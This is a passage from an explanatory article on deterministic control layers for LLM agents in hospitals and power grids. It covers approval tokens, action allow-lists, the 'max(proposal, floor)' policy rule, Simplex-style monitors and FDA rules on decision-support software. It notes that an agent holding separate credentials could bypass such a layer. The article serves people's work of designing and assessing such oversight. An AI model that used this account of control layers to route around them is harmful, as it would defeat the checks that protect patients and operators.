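# Deterministic scaffolding for LLM agents in healthcare and critical infrastructure

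## LLM agents, decision support and the problem of accepting them

Deterministic scaffolding is rule-following software that sits between a large language model (LLM) and what its output could affect, such as a prescription, a power-line breaker or a waterworks pump. Designers propose it for hospitals, grids and industrial plants because someone there must accept a system before anyone may rely on it, and LLMs are hard to accept by the usual means.

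An LLM is a program that generates text. It learns statistical relationships between words from very large collections of writing, and uses them to produce a likely continuation of whatever a user types. This lets it translate, summarise and answer questions, the uses that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists in its definition in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Because a likely continuation need not be true, an LLM can also produce false statements, known as hallucinations, in the same confident prose as correct ones.

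### From model to agent

On its own, an LLM only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of that text as a request to do something. Such a request, known as a tool call, is a short structured message that names a program and its inputs. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the software that runs the tools and keeps the exchange going, and "action space" for everything the agent can reach through it.

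*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for the control room of a high-voltage grid. It works on a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission network that takes in operating measurements. If an operator asks, for example, which voltages were out of limits at three in the afternoon, the LLM emits a tool call with the name of a simulation and the hour. The harness checks the message, runs the simulation and returns a summary, so the LLM does no electrical calculation itself. The LLM can then request another tool or write its answer. By default the loop stops after five steps. Three of the nine tools (a simulated line failure and two forecasting jobs) run only after the operator approves them, and none of the nine switches real equipment.

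The LLM's request in this example has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, and deterministic scaffolding depends on this separation between request and execution.

Many products contain an LLM but are not agents in the full sense. If a program always fetches a patient's notes, has an LLM summarise them and then stops, the programmer has chosen every step in advance. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) treats such fixed pipelines as non-autonomous because the system never selects its own next action, although it also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Autonomy is separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement, and capability as how well it does on tests. A hospital could give a very capable model no autonomy, or carelessly give a weak model full autonomy.

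### Informing, recommending and acting

Decision support is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person or another system then makes. The Greek assistant works as an LLM agent and is used as decision support, so a system can be both. An accepting body will usually care more about how far the output goes towards action than about which term applies. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a non-binding discussion paper from August 2026, uses a scale from information to fully autonomous action, which also suits control rooms.

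| Step | Hospital | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | A score for a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event | A count of voltage violations in a given hour |
| Recommending | Advice on how to adjust a patient's long-acting insulin | Advice to take a generator out of service for repair |
| Acting under supervision | The agent prepares a prescription, and a clinician signs it before it goes out | The agent prepares a switching order, and an operator approves it before it goes out |
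| Acting alone | The agent starts the orders for clot-dissolving treatment of a stroke | The agent changes a controller's settings with no operator in between |

The risk score, the insulin advice and the stroke orders are FDA's own examples, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account of the paper by the consultancy Innolitics. The other entries are illustrations, and those in the lower half of the control-room column are well ahead of ordinary practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places LLMs mostly in a company's business networks, away from the machinery.

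According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA acknowledges that informing and directing may lie on a continuum, and a chatbot can begin with general facts and become more directive as the conversation goes on. By Innolitics' account, FDA would judge the substance of an output, so adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive.

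Risk on FDA's scale depends on both an agent's autonomy and the harm that would follow from relying on a wrong output. An agent that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection therefore ranks below one that starts stroke treatment on its own. Insulin advice ranks high even though it is only information.

Supervision matters because a person can catch the agent's errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This assumes that the person checks the agent's work, and people working with a mostly reliable machine often don't.

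### Why established approval methods fit badly

In the traditional approval process, a manufacturer states what a piece of equipment is for, tests a fixed version against that purpose, and then sells that version. LLMs complicate each of these steps.

A test result is informative if the product will later behave as it did in the test, but CISA points out that engineers usually build randomness into an LLM, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Turning the randomness down does not remove all the variation, because the rest comes from sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it. They scored consistency as the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is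 the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the score measures repeatability, not correctness. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. Consistency was modest for all the models, with no reliable improvement in the newest ones, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The tasks were general web research and airline customer service, each run with a single harness, so the figures do not apply to hospital wards or control rooms. They do show that passing a test once is weak evidence of reliability. Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect flight-critical software to execute the same way every time.

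When a conventional program fails, it often crashes or returns something absurd, but an LLM's hallucination tends to look like a good answer, which makes it harder to notice. The FDA gives the example of a product that summarises a patient's visit. If it hallucinates, the summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody raised, and a clinician who reads it later has no obvious reason to doubt it.

An assessor who finds such an error will want to know why it happened. An engineer can trace a fault in rule-following software to a line of code, but an LLM has billions of internal parameters and no such line. CISA and its partners warn that this opacity makes it difficult to audit the rationale for a decision, even where regulations call for a robust audit trail. A log of the model's inputs and outputs helps an investigator reconstruct events, but it does not show why the model produced a particular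 output.

Free-text input is also hard to test. Older medical AI typically takes structured input, such as a scan in a known format, and a manufacturer can sample that range sensibly. With free text, FDA concedes that it is unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input, and slight rephrasing can change the response. Open-endedness also makes it less clear what the product is for, which matters because FDA regulates a device according to its intended use. FDA gives the example of a simple app that reports known interactions between herbs and drugs, which it would ordinarily leave alone as low risk. If the same app were built on an LLM without adequate controls, it might start to steer patients towards a different treatment. FDA would want to review that function even though the manufacturer's stated purpose had not changed.

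Finally, the model version may change. Most companies that sell an LLM product rent a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates on its own schedule. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device and has asked what contracts or technical controls could detect a supplier's update. FDA's 2024 glossary defines a "locked" model as one that gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. Read literally, this means an LLM with built-in randomness is not locked, even if nobody ever updates it. At the time of the glossary, FDA had never authorised an unlocked AI device.

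A buyer can reduce some of these difficulties more than others. A contract can require a fixed model version, and a designer can restrict the inputs, but hallucination and opacity are properties of the model itself, so no contract can remove them.

### Who accepts, and what each can refuse

"Acceptance" covers decisions by different people. A product regulator decides whether a manufacturer may sell a product for a stated purpose. In the United States, FDA does this for medical devices. It sorts devices into three classes by risk and reviews evidence before sale for most devices above the lowest class. It can refuse authorisation and, for some devices, require monitoring after sale. Manufacturers commonly get a device authorised by showing that it is similar to one already on sale. FDA thinks adding generative AI to an otherwise similar device would likely raise different questions of safety,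 which could rule out this route. These powers cover only products that meet the legal definition of a device, so software for hospital administration is probably excluded, whatever model it runs on.

A certification body judges only whether a product, or its manufacturer's way of working, meets a particular law or standard. In the European Union, independent organisations known as notified bodies do this for medical devices above the lowest risk class. Industrial suppliers hire comparable assessors for equipment that performs a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown. The assessor can withhold a certificate or withdraw it later, but a missing certificate stops a sale only where a law or a purchaser requires one.

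The organisation that will use the system makes the final decision, often through a safety officer at the hospital or plant. This officer can reject a product that every outside body has approved, or allow it only in a reduced form, for example with read-only access to data. The officer's judgement carries particular weight in infrastructure because the guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. The agencies advise owners to demand details of any AI in a vendor's product and to negotiate terms that let the operator switch AI features off.

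The officer also has the least information about the model. The developer of the foundation model knows how it was made, the product's manufacturer may know little of that, and the hospital or plant knows what the manufacturer chooses to disclose. Yet the officer is responsible for the patients and the machinery. This position probably explains much of the appeal of a layer of ordinary, inspectable software.

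### The proposal and three claims about it

The proposal is to put a deterministic control layer between the LLM and the world. This layer is rule-following software that gives the same result for the same inputs and settings. It would compute every consequential number, block any action outside a fixed list, hold risky actions for human approval and log what happened. A body deciding whether to accept the system could then base its judgement largely on software it can inspect and test by familiar methods, without having to predict everything the LLM might output.

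Advocates of this hybrid design can mean any of three things, and the evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The weakest claim about the layer is that it makes a system safer or easier to assess. This view is common among engineers in neighbouring fields. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of LLMs in computer network operations, concludes that reliability depends critically on the controls around the model, especially as the agent gains the power to make changes. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that deterministic checks can stop plausible but wrong instructions before they reach live infrastructure. Both are arguments about design and do not bind regulators.

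A stronger claim is that no LLM system should or could be accepted without the deterministic layer. This might be true because a rule requires the layer, or because nothing else satisfies assessors in practice. Guidance that only recommends deterministic checks does not establish either. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering at least one alternative, a "competency-based" evaluation modelled on clinician credentialing, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. If FDA adopted this approach, a system might be accepted for its measured performance, whatever its internal design, but so far the agency has only asked for comments.

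The strongest claim is that a sound rule-following layer is enough to make the whole system fit to accept. The Greek study gives some reason for caution. Its layer enforced four rules, on permitted tools, number of steps, operator approval and the origin of numbers, and Mylonas and colleagues found that all four held in all 590 runs with their main model. The assistant still failed its task in about one run in sixteen. Some of those failures may have been no worse than an unhelpful answer. But the layer guaranteed only the origin of the numbers in an answer. The LLM still wrote the commentary around them, and an operator under time pressure could believe it.

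## What is deterministic in a hybrid system and how the control layer works

Determinism means only that the same inputs and settings produce the same result. As Mylonas and colleagues point out, it does not mean that the inputs are certain.

In a hybrid system, "deterministic" can describe four things: the LLM's text, the order of steps, the arithmetic, and the rules that accept or reject a proposed action. A system can have any of these without the others. The Greek assistant leaves arithmetic and rule checks to ordinary software, but its LLM chooses the order of steps. An assessor needs to ask which part a vendor means by "deterministic", because repeatable text and checked actions give quite different protection.

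### Repeatable model output

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, it scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the highest-scoring token.

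Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by an AI company, explains how rounding and server load cause the variation that remains even then. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. An LLM sums very long lists of numbers for each token, and the order of addition depends partly on how many users' requests the server is processing together. That number, the batch size, changes with traffic, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

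The company tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the answers continued to diverge. When the company replaced the relevant calculation routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

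A small divergence like this can matter more for an agent. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can lead to a different tool call, which returns different data and changes everything the agent does next.

Repeatability also slows the system down. In Thinking Machines Lab's own timing test, a smaller model on one chip produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with ordinary settings and in 55 seconds with the batch-invariant routines. Improving one routine cut that to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running LLMs on servers. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that total output fell by 56% when one request in a batch needed repeatability, because every other request in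 that batch had to use the slow routines too. The paper suggests that this may be why operators have mostly kept deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

Batch size is only one of the things that vary inside a server. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied three others: how the server splits up a long prompt, whether it processes tokens all at once or one by one, and whether it reuses stored work from earlier requests. It compared raw token scores bit by bit in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server program, testing each with two versions of a key routine. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison on one small Llama model, but all four showed mismatches in every type of test on a small Gemma model. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the chosen token, so users would notice a difference less often than these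 results suggest. Qin and colleagues then built a server program with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware can now get repeatable output if it is willing to pay for it. One that rents a model over the internet usually can't, because the provider controls the servers. Even on an organisation's own hardware, the guarantee covers only identical prompts. An agent's prompt contains changing data, such as the patient's latest reading or the current load on a line, and as Hydari and Iqbal note, no setting can keep a database row from changing. The main benefit to an accepting body probably comes after an incident, when an investigator could rerun the saved prompt and get the same output, though repeatability is no evidence that the output was right.

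### A workflow fixed in code

A programmer can fix the order of the steps in code while the LLM's text still varies. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the Chinese company Alibaba. An expert's procedure becomes a program, called the blueprint. The program uses the LLM at set points for limited tasks, such as summarising an error log, and the LLM never chooses the next step.

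One of their blueprints diagnoses servers that run out of memory. The diagnosis includes copying everything in the server's memory to a file, which freezes the server, and customers notice if it is still handling their requests. The blueprint therefore doesn't start the copy until it has confirmed that the server has stopped receiving traffic. Before the company added this check, engineers saw roughly six cases a quarter of memory being copied on a server still in use, and afterwards they saw none. These are internal operating figures, not results from a controlled experiment. Still, it is easy to believe that the check caused the drop, because the program cannot reach the copying step without passing it.

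Qiu and colleagues also tested their blueprint on TravelPlanner, a public test in which a system must plan trips under many rules. With the same LLM, the blueprint produced a fully acceptable plan for 35.56% of requests, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system that divides the work among several LLM agents. They report only 11 breaches of commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, for the blueprint, compared with 275 for ATLAS. That count is hard to reconcile with their results table, in which about 46% of the blueprint's plans break at least one commonsense rule. Over the 1,000 requests they describe, that would mean more than 450 breaches, so the pass rates are safer to rely on.

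The blueprint breached the traveller's explicit demands, such as a budget, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues explain that they had focused the program's structure on the unstated, procedural rules. A fixed workflow enforces the rules written into it and leaves the rest to the LLM.

To test whether the blueprint won only because it contained more rules, Qiu and colleagues wrote the same rules into the competing systems' prompts and ran 100 of the tasks. The blueprint averaged 37.2 and the best competitor 24.5. These scores are also hard to reconcile with the main results, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, found a similar pattern with an assistant that writes investment briefings on Korean companies. When they relied on prompt instructions, some forbidden investment recommendations reached the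 reader. With the same model, checks in code blocked all of them. An external general-purpose filter also blocked them, but it rejected so much else that only 88 of 120 answers were still useful, compared with all 120 under the purpose-built checks.

A fixed workflow is also short. Qiu and colleagues give the lengths of three blueprints, which have 87, 290 and 332 lines. An assessor can read them in an afternoon, but must also check the engine that runs them. The drawback is that a fixed workflow is less flexible. On a set of simulated science experiments, the blueprint failed at tasks such as growing plants, where the right procedure depends on what the agent discovers along the way, though an ordinary LLM agent failed at those tasks too.

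Fixing the order of steps does not stop an LLM from inventing things within a step. When Qiu and colleagues removed the check that confirmed the memory analysis had found something, the program passed the LLM an empty result at the correct step, and the LLM reported a cause that did not exist.

### Calculations, rule checks and the wrong dosing table

The other two uses of "deterministic" describe calculations and rule checks. In a deterministic calculation, the LLM supplies the inputs and ordinary software works out the result. In a rule check, ordinary software compares a proposed action with written limits and allows, changes or blocks it. Neither can replace the other. For example, a program can calculate a dose correctly and still send it to the wrong patient if no rule checks the patient's identity.

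A deterministic system gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. Suppose a pharmacist building a dosing table types 10 units in a row that should contain 1. The software looks up that row correctly every time, so it is deterministic and would pass any test of repeatability, but every patient in that row receives ten times the intended dose. Qin and colleagues note that a system can satisfy their formal definition of determinism while producing wrong results.

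The table is worse than a tired nurse in one respect, because the nurse's mistakes are scattered, while an error in the table is repeated for every patient in every hospital that has a copy. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that automates engineering and space operations, cites operating experience from nuclear plants in which the most worrying cause of several systems failing together was a software fault shared by all identical copies. The established defence is a second system with a different design.

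Simplifications are harder to spot than typing errors. The Greek grid assistant has the total demand on the network at a given hour, and its simulation divides that total equally among the 20 points where the model network supplies customers, although real demand differs between points. This may be good enough for the assistant's purpose, but getting the same figures every time doesn't show whether it is.

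Deterministic software is still worth having because people can check and correct it in ways they can't with an LLM. A second pharmacist can compare the table with the approved one line by line. Once somebody corrects a wrong row, it stays correct until somebody edits it again.

### One request through the layer

An operator in the Greek control room might ask what would happen at three in the afternoon if a particular line failed. That request passes through most of the usual components of a control layer. The remaining components are in a system that Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti built for an outsourcing company (*Governed Agentic Process Automation*, 2026). That system decides how much scrutiny a new employee needs before getting access to the company's computers.

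Input validation happens before anything reaches the LLM. The staff system accepts only a structured record with fields such as role, seniority and level of data access, and it diverts any record missing a mandatory field. Validation shows that a field holds a permitted kind of value, but not that the value is true. The grid assistant takes free text, which software can't validate in the same way, so most of its checks happen after the LLM replies.

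The LLM's reply must fit a closed action set, here a final answer or a request for one of the nine tools. The control layer treats the reply as data and never runs it as code. If the reply contains a request for a tool called "open breaker", nothing happens, because the layer has no tool by that name.

Next the layer checks the arguments, the inputs that the LLM has chosen for the tool, against the tool's schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and the form each must take. A request for the 31st of June fails here, before any simulation starts. The check does not catch a valid time that differs from the one the operator gave, such as two o'clock instead of three. Mylonas and colleagues recorded a few errors of this kind.

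The layer also counts each step against a budget of five and ignores any call it has already made with the same arguments. When the budget runs out, the LLM has to answer with the information it has. The designers set separate time limits for slow tools because the budget limits only the number of steps.

A policy check then determines what the action requires. In the grid assistant, this check is a label attached to each tool, while the staff system derives the requirement from the details of each case.

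The simulated line failure is one of the tools that need approval, so the layer does not run it yet. It first creates an approval token, a single-use code tied to this operator, session, tool and set of arguments. The operator approves the action with a control on the dashboard. Typing "yes, go ahead" in the chat has no effect, because an LLM could misread a remark as consent. The token expires after 300 seconds by default, and the layer uses it up in one indivisible operation, so two quick clicks can't run the action twice. If the LLM later changes the request to a different line, the old token is not valid for it.

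The simulation then solves the power flow equations for the network without that line. Some of the control layer's most useful rules concern failure. The layer records a missing measurement as missing, not as zero, and if the solver finds no solution, it reports that the assessment is unavailable. A carelessly written program might report zero violations in both cases, which an operator would read as good news.

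The way the layer displays computed values is the least common part of the design. The layer gives each result a label, such as F1 or F2, and the LLM writes its answer with labels in place of numbers. The layer then fills in the values with their units and times. If the LLM writes a number itself or uses a label that does not exist, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results. This stops the LLM from misquoting a voltage, though it can still pick the wrong label. To help the operator catch such errors, each answer ends with a list of the results and the exact request that produced them.

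The fallback takes over when something fails. In the grid assistant, it is a fixed message stating what failed. In the staff system, ordinary rules make the decision whenever the LLM's reply is unreadable, names an option that isn't on the list, or lacks a confidence score or a reason. Pacella and colleagues require a reason because they consider an unexplained decision impossible to audit, but the software checks only that the reason field is not empty.

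The audit trail records every stage, including what the layer blocked. The grid assistant logs the use of an approval token and the completion of the action as separate events, so an investigator can find an approved action that never finished. The staff system logs the LLM's proposal beside the final decision, in a file that the software can add to but not rewrite. A safety officer can count from that log how often the layer corrected the LLM, and a rising count would be an early warning.

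The checks add little delay. In the grid assistant, they take 12 to 16 milliseconds, while the LLM takes about two seconds.

### The floor rule

Most of these components either allow or block an action. The policy check in the staff system is subtler, but its guarantee is simple enough to prove.

It applies where the designer can put the permitted actions in order of caution. Pacella and colleagues use three levels of scrutiny for a new employee: standard, enhanced and human approval required. For each case, a fixed program reads the employee's record and works out the policy floor, the least cautious level that company policy allows. High data access combined with a senior post or a contractor's status requires human approval. High access alone, or contractor status alone, requires at least enhanced scrutiny. The LLM makes its own proposal without seeing the floor. The layer then carries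 out whichever of the two is more cautious:

executed action = max(model proposal, policy floor)

When the control layer can read the LLM's proposal, it executes the larger of the proposal and the floor, so the action can't fall below the floor. If it can't read the proposal, it uses the fallback, and the designer has to make sure that the fallback also meets the floor. In the staff system, the fallback meets the floor because the same policy rules produce both.

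For a contractor with high data access, the floor is human approval, so if the LLM proposes enhanced scrutiny, the floor raises it to human approval. For an ordinary clerk, the floor is standard, so the same proposal takes effect unchanged. The LLM can therefore add caution but can't remove it. Where the floor is the most cautious option, the LLM has no influence, and the decision is the same on every run even if the LLM's proposals vary.

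If several policies apply to one case, the layer applies the strictest floor, and the proof still holds. When the company changes its policy, a programmer replaces the function that computes the floor, without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. For decisions that policy fully determines, Pacella and colleagues use a blunter override, which replaces the LLM's choice with the required one.

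The rule does not prevent excessive caution, so an LLM that sent every clerk to a manager for approval would satisfy it. It also requires options to be ranked from least to most cautious, and many medical decisions have no single ranking. For example, too much insulin is dangerous and so is too little, so neither a higher nor a lower dose is always more cautious. A designer can instead rank who decides (software, nurse or doctor) and set upper and lower limits on the dose.

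The proof also depends on three assumptions. The inputs must be valid, because the layer calculates the floor from the record it receives, and a contractor recorded as permanent staff gets the wrong floor. The policy must be correct, for the same reason as the dosing table. And the LLM must have no other route to action. If it also holds a password that lets it create accounts directly, it can bypass the layer, even though the maximum is still correct. Pacella and colleagues state that they assume the record and the policy are trustworthy and that they do not cover downstream misuse of tools.

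### An invented insulin example

The patient, rules and numbers in this example are invented and are not medical guidance. A patient takes 29 units of long-acting insulin each evening and reports a blood glucose reading to a chat assistant each morning. The control layer contains these rules:

- It accepts readings from 20 to 600 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).
- It averages the last three morning readings. Above 130 it adds 2 units to the dose, below 80 it subtracts 4, and otherwise it leaves the dose alone.
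- It never sets a dose above 30 units.
- The permitted actions, from least to most cautious, are to update the dose, to hold the change until a nurse approves it, and to change nothing and call the doctor.
- The floor is the nurse whenever the 30-unit cap has reduced the calculated dose, and the doctor whenever any of the three readings is below 70.

The patient's last two glucose readings were 162 and 171. This morning the patient writes, "one sixty-eight, but I had a late dinner." The LLM turns this into a record with a glucose value of 168 mg/dL and today's date, and proposes the action "update the dose". It cannot specify the dose itself, because the record has no field for a number of units.

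The control layer confirms that 168 is within the accepted range. The average is (162 + 171 + 168) ÷ 3 = 167, which is above 130, so the layer calculates a dose of 29 + 2 = 31 units, then caps it at 30. Because the cap changed the result, the change needs at least a nurse's approval. The LLM proposed updating the dose without that approval, but the layer applies the stricter option. It holds the change until the nurse approves it, then inserts "30 units" into the message that the LLM drafted for the patient.

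Suppose the patient's meter uses the other common unit, millimoles per litre, and the patient writes "9.3". That is the same blood glucose level, but the range check treats 9.3 as mg/dL and rejects it, so the assistant asks again. A worse error occurs if the patient writes "68" and the LLM records 168. The recorded number is plausible and passes every check, so the layer prepares a higher dose for someone who needed a call from the doctor. A designer could reduce this risk by having the layer ask the patient to confirm the recorded number before it calculates anything.

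Here, the LLM reads messages that could not be entered in any form. The five rules contain the medical judgement, and a doctor can review them on a single page.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers divided work this way long before LLMs existed. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented a method from Carnegie Mellon University for changing a control system's software while it runs. New software might contain faults that testing had missed, so the engineers kept a simple, trusted controller ready to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the design's three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no guarantee, a simple controller that is safe, and a monitor that decides which controller is in charge.

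Lui Sha, one of the originators of the idea, explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts a list, with a slow, verified program as a backup. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong result or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a human did the fast sorting.

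Controlling a machine is harder, because a monitor often can't determine whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes an easier check, which is whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the command is carried out. If not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the complex controller's command, even if it can't confirm that the command is right. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, its backup uses control rules from the older 747, and the aircraft is meant to stay within the range that the backup can handle.

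Sha also gives a medical example. After major surgery, a patient may press a button on a pump to receive more morphine. No one can verify a patient in pain, yet the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does. An LLM behind a control layer is in roughly the patient's position. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Simplex is meant to limit what an unverified component may do, not to verify it.

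Designers of LLM systems now cite Simplex as a precedent and follow it to varying degrees. In GURU, the system from Grosvenor and colleagues, learned models propose actions, a rules engine replaces the monitor, and established physics software makes the final decision. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of LLM advice for industrial plants, adopts Simplex's separation of proposal from decision but states that it does not inherit its formal guarantees.

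According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have planned for. Mylonas and colleagues assume their layer can be trusted, support that assumption with tests, and leave formal verification for future work.

The backup also differs. In Simplex, it is a working controller that can fly the aircraft. In the grid assistant, it is an error message, and in the staff system, it is a set of rules for passing the case to someone else. Those two backups are enough for systems that only advise, because a control room can run for an afternoon without its assistant. An LLM agent that adjusted a ventilator or a chemical reactor would need a backup that could take over immediately, which neither the grid assistant nor the staff system has.

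## What health regulators require

In the United States, the maker of a medical LLM tool first has to establish whether the tool is a medical device in law. Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a software function is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

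1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
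4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The criteria are law, but FDA's interpretation of them is nonbinding guidance. A manufacturer can argue for a different interpretation, though few would want to dispute the statute's meaning with the agency that enforces it.

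Small differences in the data can determine whether FDA considers software a device. FDA treats one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, which makes software that analyses it a device. It accepts that there is a continuum between the two. The user also matters, because software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. However, under separate policies, FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products.

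### Independent review of a recommendation

The fourth criterion is the hardest for an LLM to meet. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and study results for clinicians to judge whether it suits their patients. Each output should show the relevant patient data and note anything that is missing or looks wrong. Manufacturers may use other methods if clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations themselves.

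None of this excludes LLMs. FDA names AI techniques among the approaches a manufacturer might describe, and it doesn't ask for an account of the model's internal workings. It does say that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to a particular patient, for example which items in the record matched which conditions in a guideline. An LLM can write such an explanation, but that text is also generated and may not reflect what produced the recommendation. If ordinary software does the matching, it can list the matches it used. A deterministic layer therefore makes this criterion easier to meet, although FDA does not require one.

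The clinician also needs time to review. FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion because urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. This bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the earlier 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

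The main change concerns software that gives a clinician a single recommendation. In 2022, FDA took the view that exempt software should offer options, so software that gave one specific answer was a device. FDA still reads the statute that way, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets all the other criteria. This is called enforcement discretion. The product is still legally a device, and FDA could withdraw the policy without new legislation.

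FDA's examples show that the concession is narrow. Software may predict a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it remains a focus of FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software may recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms and previous treatment, but not if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. It may assign a patient with chronic back pain to a single course of care, but not one whose pain follows an accident.

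Commentators disagree about how much FDA's updates change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA made them without asking for public comment. The change is probably substantial for LLM products, since a chat assistant tends to give one answer where older decision support would have given a list.

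The FDA allows software to present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If an LLM decides case by case whether that condition holds, the product's regulatory status depends on an estimate the manufacturer can't fully test in advance. A fixed rule about when to show alternatives would be easier to defend.

### Two LLM tools on either side of the line

A hypothetical tool reads the record of a patient with asthma and gives the doctor a list of approved treatments, with the guideline passage that supports each one. It uses no images or signals, it advises a professional, and the decision can wait while the doctor reads the passages. FDA's examples of software that is not a device include almost the same function, though without mentioning LLMs. The asthma tool is probably exempt if its explanations are adequate.

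The tool stays exempt only while it is limited to that function. If the doctor can type "she can't breathe, what do I give her now?" and get an answer, the tool is supporting an urgent decision. The manufacturer could tell users not to ask such questions, but code that detects and blocks them would be better evidence of what the product is for.

By contrast, the insulin assistant in the previous section's invented example is a device, because it tells a patient how much insulin to take. Its control layer doesn't change this, since the statutory definition depends on purpose, data and user. The software would still be a device if the LLM were removed.

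If the company redesigned the software to advise a nurse instead, it would have to argue that three morning readings from a finger-prick meter are not a pattern, since they fall somewhere between a single result and a continuous stream. The software also gives one specific dose, so it would need FDA's enforcement discretion, which might not apply because another dose could well be clinically appropriate. A careful manufacturer would probably ask FDA before selling it.

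### The August 2026 discussion paper

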